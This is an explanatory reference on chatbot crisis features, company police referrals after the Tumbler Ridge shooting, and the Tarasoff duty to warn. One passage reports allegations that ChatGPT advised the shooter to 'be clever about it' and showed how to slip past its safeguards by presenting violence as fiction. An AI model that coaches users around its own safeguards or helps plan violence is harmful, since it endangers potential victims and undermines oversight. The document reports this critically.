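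OpenAI tested the notes and related training on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. They raised the rate of safe responses across several conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so it is hard to know how large the gains are. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

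The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, but the accuracy average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, most notes could contain a small error, or five in six could be perfect and the sixth badly wrong. A note that wrongly records a suicide plan is much worse for a user than one that gets a date wrong.

A mistaken note might only make ChatGPT unusually cautious for a while, and the user may never find out why. OpenAI does not specify in its announcement how long it keeps the notes or whether users can read, correct or delete them. It presents the notes as context for ChatGPT's replies but does not say whether the people who review contact alerts or threats can also see them. The message about the brother, for example, might produce a note that the user felt desperate and wanted revenge. That note would help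 ChatGPT respond carefully the next day, but a reviewer could read it as evidence of a threat.

### Does OpenAI report suicidal users to the police?

In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, OpenAI said it was not currently referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for people's privacy and "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". In the same post, it allowed police referrals for imminent threats of serious physical harm to other people.

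A few weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the policy might change for minors. In an interview covered by ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*, Altman called it "very reasonable" for OpenAI to contact the authorities about young people if it could not reach their parents. He also roughly estimated that 1,500 people a week might die by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT. He based this figure on the number of suicides worldwide and the share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT.

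OpenAI then committed to trying to contact the parents of a minor in distress and, if it couldn't reach them, contacting the authorities in cases of imminent harm, according to *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*. At the end of September 2025, it was still working on the process for doing so. Its current help page on parental controls doesn't describe such a process.

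For adults, the policy appears to be unchanged. When OpenAI explained its police referrals in April 2026, it mentioned only risks to other people. For users at risk of self-harm, it listed crisis resources, encouragement to contact professionals or loved ones and, in the most serious cases, advice to seek emergency help. But OpenAI did not repeat its August 2025 statement, which it had limited with the word "currently", so it has described its present practice without promising to keep it. Meta, by contrast, plans to contact emergency services about adults as well as teenagers.

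The distinction between self-harm and harm to others is also hard to apply when a message suggests both. A reviewer might open the conversation about the brother because of its first sentence, "I can't keep doing this", and then read the threat. OpenAI does not explain whether staff reviewing a possible alert to a trusted contact may pass the case to the team that handles violence. If they may, someone who signed up for support could face an account ban or a police referral.

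### Whether prompts and alerts help

A crisis prompt can help only if it appears when someone needs it and the person acts on it. Prompts often don't appear when needed. Moen's review of published tests, *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (2026), reports that one consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 test scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. In another test, none of 29 mental health chatbots met a full standard for responding to a crisis. These results don't show how often Claude.ai's banner appears when it should, and Anthropic's descriptions of its classifier include no error rates.

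Anthropic has published more about Claude's replies. In late 2025, it asked Claude models to continue real conversations about mental health struggles, which users had shared as feedback. Many of these conversations were with older models that had sometimes responded badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. A better reply may matter more to the user than a banner, but the test didn't measure whether people contacted a helpline or how they fared afterwards.

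Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025 even though ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line to her. It is unclear whether she contacted it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she had confided for months in a ChatGPT therapist persona called Harry, while her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, argues that people who intend to die need a connection to someone trained to assess their risk and get them into care.

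Anthropic's help page refers to unnamed studies showing that crisis counseling reduces distress, but such studies concern people who have reached a counselor. To learn what a banner adds, a company would have to compare how many people contact a helpline after seeing it with how many similar people do so after seeing a different message or none. Anthropic could at least count how often users open the helpline link. Neither company gives such figures in its descriptions of these features.

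The evidence for contact alerts is also indirect. OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection protects people against suicide. A call from a friend would plausibly help, but it may seem less supportive if a ChatGPT notice prompted it. OpenAI has not reported how many alerts it has sent, how often contacts reached the person, or what happened next.

Few people may have set up Trusted Contact. When a colleague of the reporter created a new account for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), ChatGPT did not mention the feature during setup. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT initially suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. It also said the feature did not yet work in voice conversations.

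Even so, some people seem to want these alerts. In focus groups held by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived attempts said it would help to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, doubts that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts will respond to a chatbot's suggestion. Many people who are seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden to others, which makes them less likely to ask a friend to be their contact.

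### What consent in advance covers

Trusted Contact resembles a psychiatric advance directive, in which people state while they are well how they want others to treat them in a crisis. An alert is easier to justify, even if the user objects at the time, because the user has already chosen who will be alerted and OpenAI has told them roughly what the contact will learn.

The user has much less control over what the contact does next. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to listen, ask directly about suicide, help the person find support, and call emergency services if they believe the person may be in immediate danger. A flag can therefore lead to a police visit even though OpenAI never calls the police.

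The contact usually knows the user far better than OpenAI's reviewers do, and may know, for example, that the user is writing a crime novel. But the contact hasn't seen the conversation. If the user doesn't answer the phone, a frightened contact who has only a two-sentence notice may well call the police. Including an excerpt of the conversation might prevent some of these calls, but it would greatly reduce the user's privacy. OpenAI's advice to discuss the arrangement beforehand is sensible, because the user and contact can agree on what kind of check-in would help and what to do if the user doesn't respond.

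Consent to these alerts should not count as consent to everything else OpenAI might do with signs of distress. If a user agrees to let OpenAI send their sister a short notice, that agreement does not cover keeping lasting notes about the user's mental state or using a flag to make a decision about their account.

### When the contact is the danger

The design works badly if the contact is the person the user fears. A controlling partner could insist on being named, or a supportive partner could become abusive later. Each account can have only one contact, so the user can't add a safer person without removing the first, and OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* says that removed contacts are notified. OpenAI tells them that a removal can have different reasons, including ineligibility because of age, but that is unlikely to convince a suspicious partner.

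Withholding the transcript gives the user some protection, since the abuser doesn't learn what they wrote about the relationship. But knowing that the user has talked about suicide is enough for the abuser to discredit them in a custody dispute or justify watching them more closely. OpenAI could reduce the danger by letting users pause alerts without telling the contact, or cancel an alert after the warning, although a suicidal person might do either for the wrong reason. For adults, the freedom to cancel seems worth that risk, because without it some people will avoid the feature or stop confiding in ChatGPT.

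Teenagers have fewer ways to avoid an alert. A teenager may be in distress because a parent is violent or because they fear being outed. An alert without a transcript would not reveal a teenager's sexuality, but it would probably prompt questions at home. A reviewer who reads about abuse in the conversation is well placed to see that telling the parent could make things worse. OpenAI has not explained in its description of parental alerts what reviewers do in that case. It should let them withhold the alert and involve someone else, such as a child-protection service.

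### The case for acting without consent

Rottenberg's death is a strong argument for going further than an opt-in feature. She told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, and a person who hides such thoughts from everyone else is unlikely to nominate a contact. A suicidal crisis can also distort judgement and then pass. Because of an unwanted intervention, someone may live long enough to change their mind and be grateful for it. On this view, respecting a refusal made in despair gives too much weight to a temporary state.

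That argument is most convincing when a company knows that someone is about to die. Usually it has only an uncertain score and perhaps a reviewer's reading of the transcript. Those are weak grounds for a police visit or an involuntary hospital stay, either of which can do serious harm. People who hide their thoughts from their families might also hide them from the chatbot if they expected it to tell someone. They would then lose the one place where they had spoken openly, and the company couldn't offer them help.

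Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT ran to nearly 1,800 pages over months, so it had time to try something less drastic than an emergency call. It could have repeatedly asked her to involve someone she trusted, or offered to help her write to her parents. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Nobody can know whether these steps would have saved her, but they would not have risked a false alarm to the police or breached her privacy.

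Companies can also make it much easier to reach a person than a banner does. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom users could contact directly through ChatGPT. A user who accepted this help would speak to someone trained to assess the risk, who would then decide whether to call emergency services. Calling them without consent is easiest to defend when the user has described an imminent plan and has not responded to offers of help, and a qualified reviewer has judged the danger real. The case is stronger for a child whose parents can't be reached than for an adult who has refused help.

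## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the police referrals that followed

OpenAI appears not to report adults to the police when they are a danger only to themselves, but it does report some users who may harm other people. The question of when to report them became urgent on 10 February 2026, after an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier without telling the police. The company has since loosened its criteria for police referrals, and it made more than 200 between July and September 2026. A few referrals have reached the courts, including one by Anthropic.

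### From a ban to a mass shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse detectors flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar. The detectors scan for possible support for violence, among other things, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Staff debated whether to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its usage policy but did not refer it to the police, because it decided the account did not show a credible and imminent risk of harm to others.

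The following February, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and a staff member before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured. News of the ban came out less than two weeks later.

Canadian officials summoned OpenAI's safety team and warned that they would regulate the company if it did not change. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that OpenAI then promised to tighten its safety measures and set up a direct channel for contacting the police. In April, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted law enforcement. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient."

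Eby had also said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. It could have warned the police in June 2025, but that would have helped only if it led to action that still had an effect eight months later. Officers might have removed weapons from the home or put Van Rootselaar in touch with a mental health service. They might also have talked briefly at the door and closed the case.

The family of a seriously injured girl has sued OpenAI for negligence, and several other victims and families have also filed lawsuits. In September, British Columbia sued the company in California for failing to warn the police about conversations it had flagged, as reported in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

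### What ChatGPT reportedly told the shooter

That same week, the American magazine Mother Jones published an account of what it said were Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), a version that ran in the Canadian magazine The Tyee, quotes the chatbot as advising her to "be clever about it." ChatGPT reportedly explained how she could get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying'* (2026) pointed out that the article does not disclose its sources.

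Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, said she was shocked by a report on the shooter's ChatGPT conversations (The Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, 2026). By the next day, she had asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that someone would be accountable for what AI systems do (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). The federal government said the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, and Follman was still trying to get answers from the company at that point (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, 2026).

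If the account is accurate, OpenAI's mistakes began before anyone had to decide whether to contact the police, because ChatGPT was giving help it should have refused. The account also makes the novelist's case harder to resolve. If a detector exempts conversations labeled "fiction", it will miss people who use the label as cover, but if it ignores the label, it will keep flagging novelists. Human reviewers have the same problem, since a transcript may not show whether a novel exists.

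OpenAI is also resisting a request from British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who asked in February for details of its policies and of its applications' "specific interactions" with Van Rootselaar. The company did not comply, so the commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the information. By the end of October, OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

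British Columbia's independent privacy commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses and whether that use was appropriate, including whether the responses could influence behavior. The investigation is not about the missing police referral, but the province is suing OpenAI for sharing too little about a user with the police. The two positions are compatible, because a company can be wrong to keep quiet about a serious threat and also mishandle everything else people tell it.

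### How a flag becomes a police referral

On 28 April 2026, three days after news of Altman's apology, OpenAI described its process for handling possible violence. The process begins with automated detection, which uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, a technique that compares files with digital fingerprints of known harmful material. These systems examine how people behave on the service as well as what they write.

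Trained reviewers then dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on. They consider both the conversation and any pattern in the user's behavior over time, because an automated system can detect a worrying signal without capturing what the person meant. Users can appeal a ban, which can extend to their other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop banned users from opening new ones.

A small share of cases goes to an in-depth investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk using structured criteria that OpenAI has not published. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies law enforcement.

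OpenAI can ban users for breaking its rules, which cover threats, intimidation and harassment as well as planning an attack. It reports users to the police only if it thinks they may soon hurt someone else. Van Rootselaar's account met the threshold for a ban but not for a police report.

The gap between them makes sense, since many people who type threats into a chatbot will never attack anyone. But after OpenAI bans a user, it can't see whether a vague interest in violence turns into a plan, unless the user returns under another account. The ban is therefore usually the company's last chance to pass on what it knows, even though the danger may not yet look imminent.

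### Would the new criteria have caught her?

OpenAI's referral criteria no longer require a user to state the target, means and timing of an attack. This is a sensible change because people rarely tell a chatbot their complete plan, and the old criteria would miss someone who described a weapon and a grievance but gave no date. If Van Rootselaar's conversations in June 2025 did not meet the old criteria because one of these details was missing, the new criteria would make a referral much more likely.

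But OpenAI has kept the word "imminent", and in June 2025 the attack was still eight months away. Reviewers couldn't have known that, so the outcome would have depended on how soon they thought she might act. They could reach the same decision again if they read the word strictly, while a reading loose enough to include anyone who might act within a year would exclude few people.

The argument for reporting her is that a company which considers someone too dangerous to use a chatbot has arguably seen enough to warn somebody. But reviewers see many accounts that look alarming and can tell only in hindsight which one belonged to a killer, so a rule that catches her has to apply to all of them.

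To illustrate with invented figures, suppose OpenAI bans 10,000 accounts for violence in a year, and ten of them belong to people who will go on to attack someone. Under strict criteria, it reports 100 of the accounts to the police, including three of the ten attackers. Under flexible criteria, it reports 800, including eight of the ten. By switching to the flexible criteria, OpenAI would report five more attackers and 695 more people who would have hurt nobody, or 139 for each additional attacker.

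Some people would accept that exchange to prevent a school shooting. It looks much worse if the police send armed officers to everyone referred than if they first check whether the person owns a gun or has threatened anyone before. The right threshold for a company to refer a user therefore depends partly on how the police respond, which the company doesn't control and which varies between countries.

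Flexible criteria also take longer to apply, because a reviewer has to infer a plan that the user never stated. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, OpenAI had too few reviewers to keep up. Under that pressure, staff may report people as a precaution or dismiss cases they have barely read, and an outsider would struggle to tell which was happening.

### The man who threatened his former girlfriend

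The clearest example in favor of police referrals is the case of Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today, Zhou began telling ChatGPT about a breakup in March 2026. He wrote about his former girlfriend's interests and the places she often went, his jealousy of other men and his hope of getting back together. He soon threatened to rape and kill her and then kill himself, writing, "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month."

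OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office two months of his messages, which by then included threats against the woman's family. A deputy who read them concluded that they showed rehearsal and planning rather than "vague emotional outbursts."

The police then checked on the woman, who was 21. She told them that Zhou had been jealous and controlling, and that she had ended the relationship by phone because she was afraid of how he would react in person. She had blocked him, but he kept contacting her from numbers generated by apps. She had saved many of his messages, some of them threatening. This evidence showed that Zhou was already harassing her, and it didn't depend on OpenAI's reading of a conversation.

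Deputies arrested him that month. On 13 August, he pleaded guilty to three felonies. EFE's Spanish-language report *Estados Unidos* lists them as written threats to kill or injure, cyberstalking involving a credible threat, and unlawful use of a communication device. He faced up to 25 years in prison, but the judge withheld a formal finding of guilt and sentenced him to eight years of probation, so he has no felony conviction on his record.

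Zhou must also wear an ankle monitor for two years and attend counseling, according to Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*, an article for the conservative site The Daily Wire. The judge accepted the agreement only because the woman had approved it. Zhou's lawyer described a "difficult mental health episode" and said his client owned no guns and was not violent.

No one can know whether Zhou would have killed the woman, but the referral was justified anyway. He had named a victim and a deadline, and the police found that she was frightened and that he was still pursuing her. The case is little help in judging OpenAI's looser criteria, because Zhou's messages were explicit enough to meet a strict standard too.

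### The farmer in Brazil

The second case is much less certain. Brazilian authorities accuse a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo of using ChatGPT for two months to plan the killing of his eight-year-old son and an attack on the police. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody. On 13 August, the day Zhou pleaded guilty, the authorities released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

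His lawyer says he is not guilty. Rijo, who summarizes a news report that relied on the BBC, mentions no weapon, earlier threat or witness. Brazilian investigators may have such evidence, but the public account of the case is based on what he typed.

A threat to kill a child is among the most serious threats, and it was reasonable to keep the father away from his son while investigators looked into it. Holding him in custody for 54 days is harder to defend if the messages turn out to be most of the evidence. He lost those weeks whatever a court eventually decides, and any estimate of the harm from false referrals should count them as serious.

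In both cases, OpenAI told the FBI, which then had to find the right authority and persuade it to act. An American company may have no better way to reach a police force in rural Brazil. But every step takes time, which is a problem for a system meant for imminent danger, and each new office knows less than the last about how the flag arose.

### A threat typed to Claude

Anthropic's referral concerned a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida. According to the arrest report, she told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors conversations for key phrases and potentially threatening content. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that her statements were sent to human reviewers because of their severity, and that the reviewers reported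 her to law enforcement.

Deputies arrested her at home without incident. By 30 September, four days after the first message, she faced a felony charge under a Florida law on written threats of mass shootings and terrorism. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for 2 November. Neither Constantin nor Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, reports that deputies found a gun.

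The sheriff, Carmine Marceno, said she had told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". That could be an excuse, and a statement about a new gun would worry any reviewer. But many people plausibly use chatbots this way, and people write things in diaries that they would never say to the person concerned, partly to avoid acting on them.

The charge is odd in that a threat normally frightens someone because it reaches them, but the sheriff's office apparently learned of this one only because Anthropic passed it on. If she had a gun and meant to use it, the referral may have saved lives. But if she was venting, she is being prosecuted for words no one would have seen without the company's monitoring. The police could have investigated which was true without charging her for the words alone.

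Anthropic's privacy policy allows police referrals in more cases than OpenAI's criteria do. The policy, in force since 10 September 2026, permits disclosure to law enforcement when Anthropic believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The harm doesn't have to be imminent, and "any person" includes the user, so the wording would let Anthropic call the police about someone who was suicidal. In practice, Anthropic may apply a much stricter test internally.

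Some coverage implies that Anthropic has reported other users. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, calls the woman's conversation "at least the third such conversation to reach police since August". The headline doesn't attribute the earlier two to Anthropic, and Zhou's case, which became news in August, may be one of them. No court record or company statement cited in the coverage confirms a second Anthropic referral. Anthropic had not commented publicly on the first referral when the arrest became national news.

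### Half of the conversation

In both OpenAI cases, investigators seem to have received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The deputy in Palm Beach County reviewed a log that contained only Zhou's messages. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over his client's text but not the chatbot's replies. The reports on the Florida woman do not say whether deputies saw Claude's replies.

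The chatbot's replies can change what a user's message means. Suppose the person who wrote about their brother later types, "Friday, when he gets home from work." Read after an angry message and without the chatbot's replies, this looks like the time of an attack. If the chatbot had just asked, "When could you talk to him about what happened?", it looks like a time to talk. Similarly, a user's "yes" can't be understood without the question it answers.

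A chatbot's replies could also make a case more serious. A user who kept rephrasing a request after the chatbot refused would seem more determined. If the chatbot encouraged a vulnerable user, a court would want to know that before deciding how much blame the user deserved. The September report on Tumbler Ridge alleges something close to this.

OpenAI could have a good reason for withholding the replies, since a company that discloses data without a legal demand should probably disclose as little as it can, and the threat is in the user's messages. But the replies are also the part of the record most likely to embarrass OpenAI, so it has an interest in leaving them out, whatever its motive. Including them also wouldn't expose much more about the user, because investigators already have everything the user typed.

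The omission mattered less in Zhou's case because his victim had kept his messages to her. It matters most when the conversation is the main evidence, as it may be in Brazil. Police who receive only the prompts also can't check the judgement of OpenAI's reviewers, who presumably read both sides of the conversation before deciding the danger was real.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

When OpenAI disclosed its third-quarter total on 30 October, it said the referrals were making "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots." Rijo found that it supported this with links to two news reports. One is about the Brazilian farmer, and the other is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, which appears to be Zhou's.

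These cases are weak evidence for the claim. The farmer denies the accusation, and Zhou admitted to threats and stalking, which are serious crimes but do not establish that he would have committed murder. Both referrals also fall outside the quarter in question, since deputies arrested Zhou in May and the farmer, who was released on 13 August after 54 days, must have entered custody around 20 June. OpenAI has given no public example of what happened after any of the 200.

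OpenAI also does not break down the total by users' country or separate threats against a named person from plans for mass attacks. It gives no figure for any earlier quarter, so the effect of the looser criteria on the number of referrals is unknown.

OpenAI had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 200 referrals a quarter comes to about one for every four million users. It is reassuring that most people are very unlikely ever to be reported, but so few referrals may offer little protection against attacks. The worked example earlier in this reference supposed that one user in a million, or 800 people, was planning an attack in a given week. At about 15 a week, OpenAI's referrals would cover only about 2% of those people, even if all of them were correct. Either far fewer users are planning attacks than the example assumed, or OpenAI misses nearly all of them.

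An error rate would be difficult to calculate even with full access to the cases. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, the referral may have prevented one or there may never have been any danger, and the two look the same afterwards. OpenAI could still report what the police said they found, such as a weapon, a frightened victim, an earlier threat or nothing. A high share of cases with independent evidence, as in Zhou's case, would suggest that OpenAI's reviewers have good judgement.

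Such a check is feasible because there are few referrals. One outside auditor who spent two hours on each file could review 200 referrals in ten working weeks. To estimate how many dangerous people OpenAI missed, the auditor would also need a sample of the cases that reviewers had dismissed or ended with a ban. Van Rootselaar's account would have been among the cases that ended with a ban.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026 and include anonymized examples, policy changes and "relevant data". The company has not said which figures the report will contain, and it has not committed to reporting referrals by country, the number of bans or the outcomes of cases. As worded, the promise would allow OpenAI to publish only selected success stories.

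### Referrals and government demands

OpenAI is more forthcoming about government requests for data. Its *Trust & transparency* page divides six months of requests into three kinds. Non-content requests are for information about an account, such as who holds it, and content requests are for the conversations themselves. Emergency requests are for urgent situations.

| | Police referrals | Government requests |
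|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | OpenAI | A government agency |
| Period covered | July–September 2026 | January–June 2026 |
| Number | Over 200 | 620 non-content, 146 content, 28 emergency |
| Breakdown | None | By type of request |

The 146 content requests average about 73 a quarter. If that rate continued into the summer, OpenAI volunteered user information to law enforcement more than twice as often as governments asked for users' conversations. The comparison is rough, since one request can cover several accounts and some requests may follow a referral, when the police want more than the original tip contained. But it suggests that people worried about the police learning what they type have at least as much reason to watch the company's own decisions as official demands.

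Data requests and referrals also have different checks. An agency that wants data has to submit legal process, and OpenAI examines the request before answering. When the company makes a referral, no outsider assesses the evidence before the police receive it, and the user can't object because they don't know about it. Without these checks, a referral can reach the police quickly, which is its purpose in an emergency. Their absence is also why the public needs better figures on referrals than on requests, but the figures on referrals are currently worse.

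OpenAI can count what it reports. The same page puts the number of reports the company made to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation material in the first half of 2026 at 126,597.

### When the user threatens both

Zhou threatened to kill his former girlfriend and then himself, and Van Rootselaar died by suicide after killing eight people. OpenAI has separate policies for threats to others and for suicide risk, and a user who expresses both intentions falls under both policies.

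The threatened person's interests have to come first when the threat is credible. The woman in Florida had never agreed to keep Zhou's secrets, and his despair did not make her any safer. A wish to die may even make a threat more dangerous, because someone who doesn't expect to survive has little reason to fear prison.

That reasoning becomes harmful if a company reverses it and treats suicidal thoughts as evidence that a person is violent. Most suicidal people don't threaten anyone. If mentioning suicide made an angry remark more likely to reach the police, people would learn not to mention suicide. The threat to someone else should therefore meet the referral standard on its own, and a reviewer should ask whether the case would justify calling the police if the user had never mentioned suicide.

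When a company refers a user to the police, it should tell them if the user may be suicidal, because an armed confrontation could kill the user. It can also ask for a mental health crisis team to attend, where one is available. Telling the police gives up some of the user's privacy, but it is meant to protect the user as well as the victim.

A newer safeguard could make these cases worse. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone fixates on violence or on seriously harming another person, and that it may pause the account if this happens several times. This would stop a user from rehearsing an attack with the chatbot. But if the same user has just written that they want to die, it would also cut them off during a crisis, before anyone had asked what they meant. ChatGPT should at least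 show a helpline before it closes such a chat.

The message about the brother is a milder version of the same problem. "I can't keep doing this" could mean suicide, and "he should find out how it feels" could be a threat. The second sentence names a person but contains no plan, so on its own it falls well short of justifying a police referral, and the despair in the first should not count toward one. ChatGPT should ask whether the user is thinking of suicide and, separately, what they want to happen to their brother. If the user says they want an apology, a reviewer can close the case. If they say they are on their way to his house with a weapon, OpenAI should call the police and tell them about both sentences.

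## The Tarasoff ruling and whether its duty to warn fits a chatbot

OpenAI and Anthropic choose when to tell the police about a user. Therapists in most American states have less choice because of the duty to warn, a legal duty to act when a client seriously threatens another person. That duty began with the Tarasoff ruling, which concerned a 1969 killing in California. Families from Tumbler Ridge are now suing OpenAI for staying silent about the shooter, so courts may have to decide whether a chatbot company has a similar duty.

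### A threat disclosed in therapy

In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, was seeing a psychologist, Lawrence Moore, at the university's hospital. He told Moore he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff.

The Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) recounts what Tarasoff's parents said happened next. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police to help. Officers detained Poddar, but he seemed rational to them, and they released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine Poddar. He also asked the police to return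 Moore's letter and told staff to destroy Moore's therapy notes. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

Moore had therefore done what OpenAI does when it refers a user to the police, and it didn't save her.

### The rulings of 1974 and 1976

Tarasoff's parents sued the therapists, the police and the university. The trial court dismissed the case, but in 1974 California's Supreme Court ruled that the therapists had a duty to warn. *Where the Public Peril Begins* (Buckner and Firestone, 2000) reports that many observers thought the decision was an aberration that other states were unlikely to follow.

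The court reheard the case and in 1976 replaced the duty to warn with a broader duty to protect. This duty applies when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else. The therapist must then use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The court allowed the parents to pursue their claim that the therapists should have warned their daughter, without finding that Moore and his colleagues had been negligent.

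People normally have no legal duty to control another person's actions or to warn those the person may hurt. Courts make an exception when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. The Tarasoff judges decided that treating a patient creates such a relationship, and cited older cases in which doctors were liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease.

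The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court accepted that prediction is difficult, but considered unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. It reasoned that a warning does much less harm to a patient than confinement. The opinion's best-known sentence is "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," but the court also told therapists not to reveal threats routinely, and to protect the patient's privacy as far as possible when they had to reveal one.

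### The dissents

Justice William Clark argued that the new duty would cause "a net increase in violence". Without a promise of confidentiality, he wrote, some people would avoid therapy, others would hide their violent thoughts, and those who spoke openly would stop trusting a therapist who reported them. Many patients make threats but very few carry them out, so the duty would disrupt treatment for many people to reach the few who would become violent. Clark also expected therapists to protect themselves from lawsuits by issuing warnings or confining patients when in doubt.

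Justice Stanley Mosk agreed that the case could proceed, because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. But he objected to holding therapists liable for failing to predict violence they should have foreseen, which he said would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". He would have imposed a duty to warn only on a therapist who had actually concluded that a patient was dangerous.

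### How the states differ now

The duty to warn had become law across much of the United States within about a decade, according to *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five*. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, the legal scholar Anat Lior (2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it, and 4 that recognize no form of the duty.

The law varies by state. Arizona requires a therapist to act only if the patient makes an explicit threat of imminent serious harm to an identifiable victim and appears to have the intent and ability to carry it out. Texas lets therapists disclose a threat but doesn't require it. California changed its law in 2013 so that therapists have only a duty to protect. *No duty to warn in California* (2014) explains that a therapist who notifies both the victim and the police gains immunity from lawsuits, but may do something else if a warning could make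 the patient more dangerous.

Therapists rarely lose these cases on appeal. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* found 70 appellate cases between 1985 and 2006, with six verdicts for the people suing. Laws that require a warning seemed to protect therapists best, perhaps because they spell out what a therapist must do.

AI companies are in much the same position as therapists in states that allow them to warn but don't require it. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) points out that the US Stored Communications Act lets platforms volunteer user data in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury, but doesn't require them to. It is uncertain whether the law covers chatbots. Judge Jacqueline Corley, who is hearing the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits in California, recently found that OpenAI had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT.

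### The argument for extending the duty

A lawyer who wanted to apply *Tarasoff* to an AI company would need to establish four things:

1. The company has a special relationship with the user or with the person in danger.
2. It could foresee the violence.
3. It could identify the person at risk.
4. Imposing a duty would make people safer overall.

The first three come from the ruling and the cases that followed it. The fourth is a policy question, but it matters in court too, because the judges openly treated a legal duty as a conclusion about policy.

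American courts may not settle the issue soon. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. If those motions succeed, a Canadian court will have to decide what the company owed the victims. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a Minnesota law journal, concludes that courts must still decide whether existing law is enough to make companies liable.

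### Is there a special relationship?

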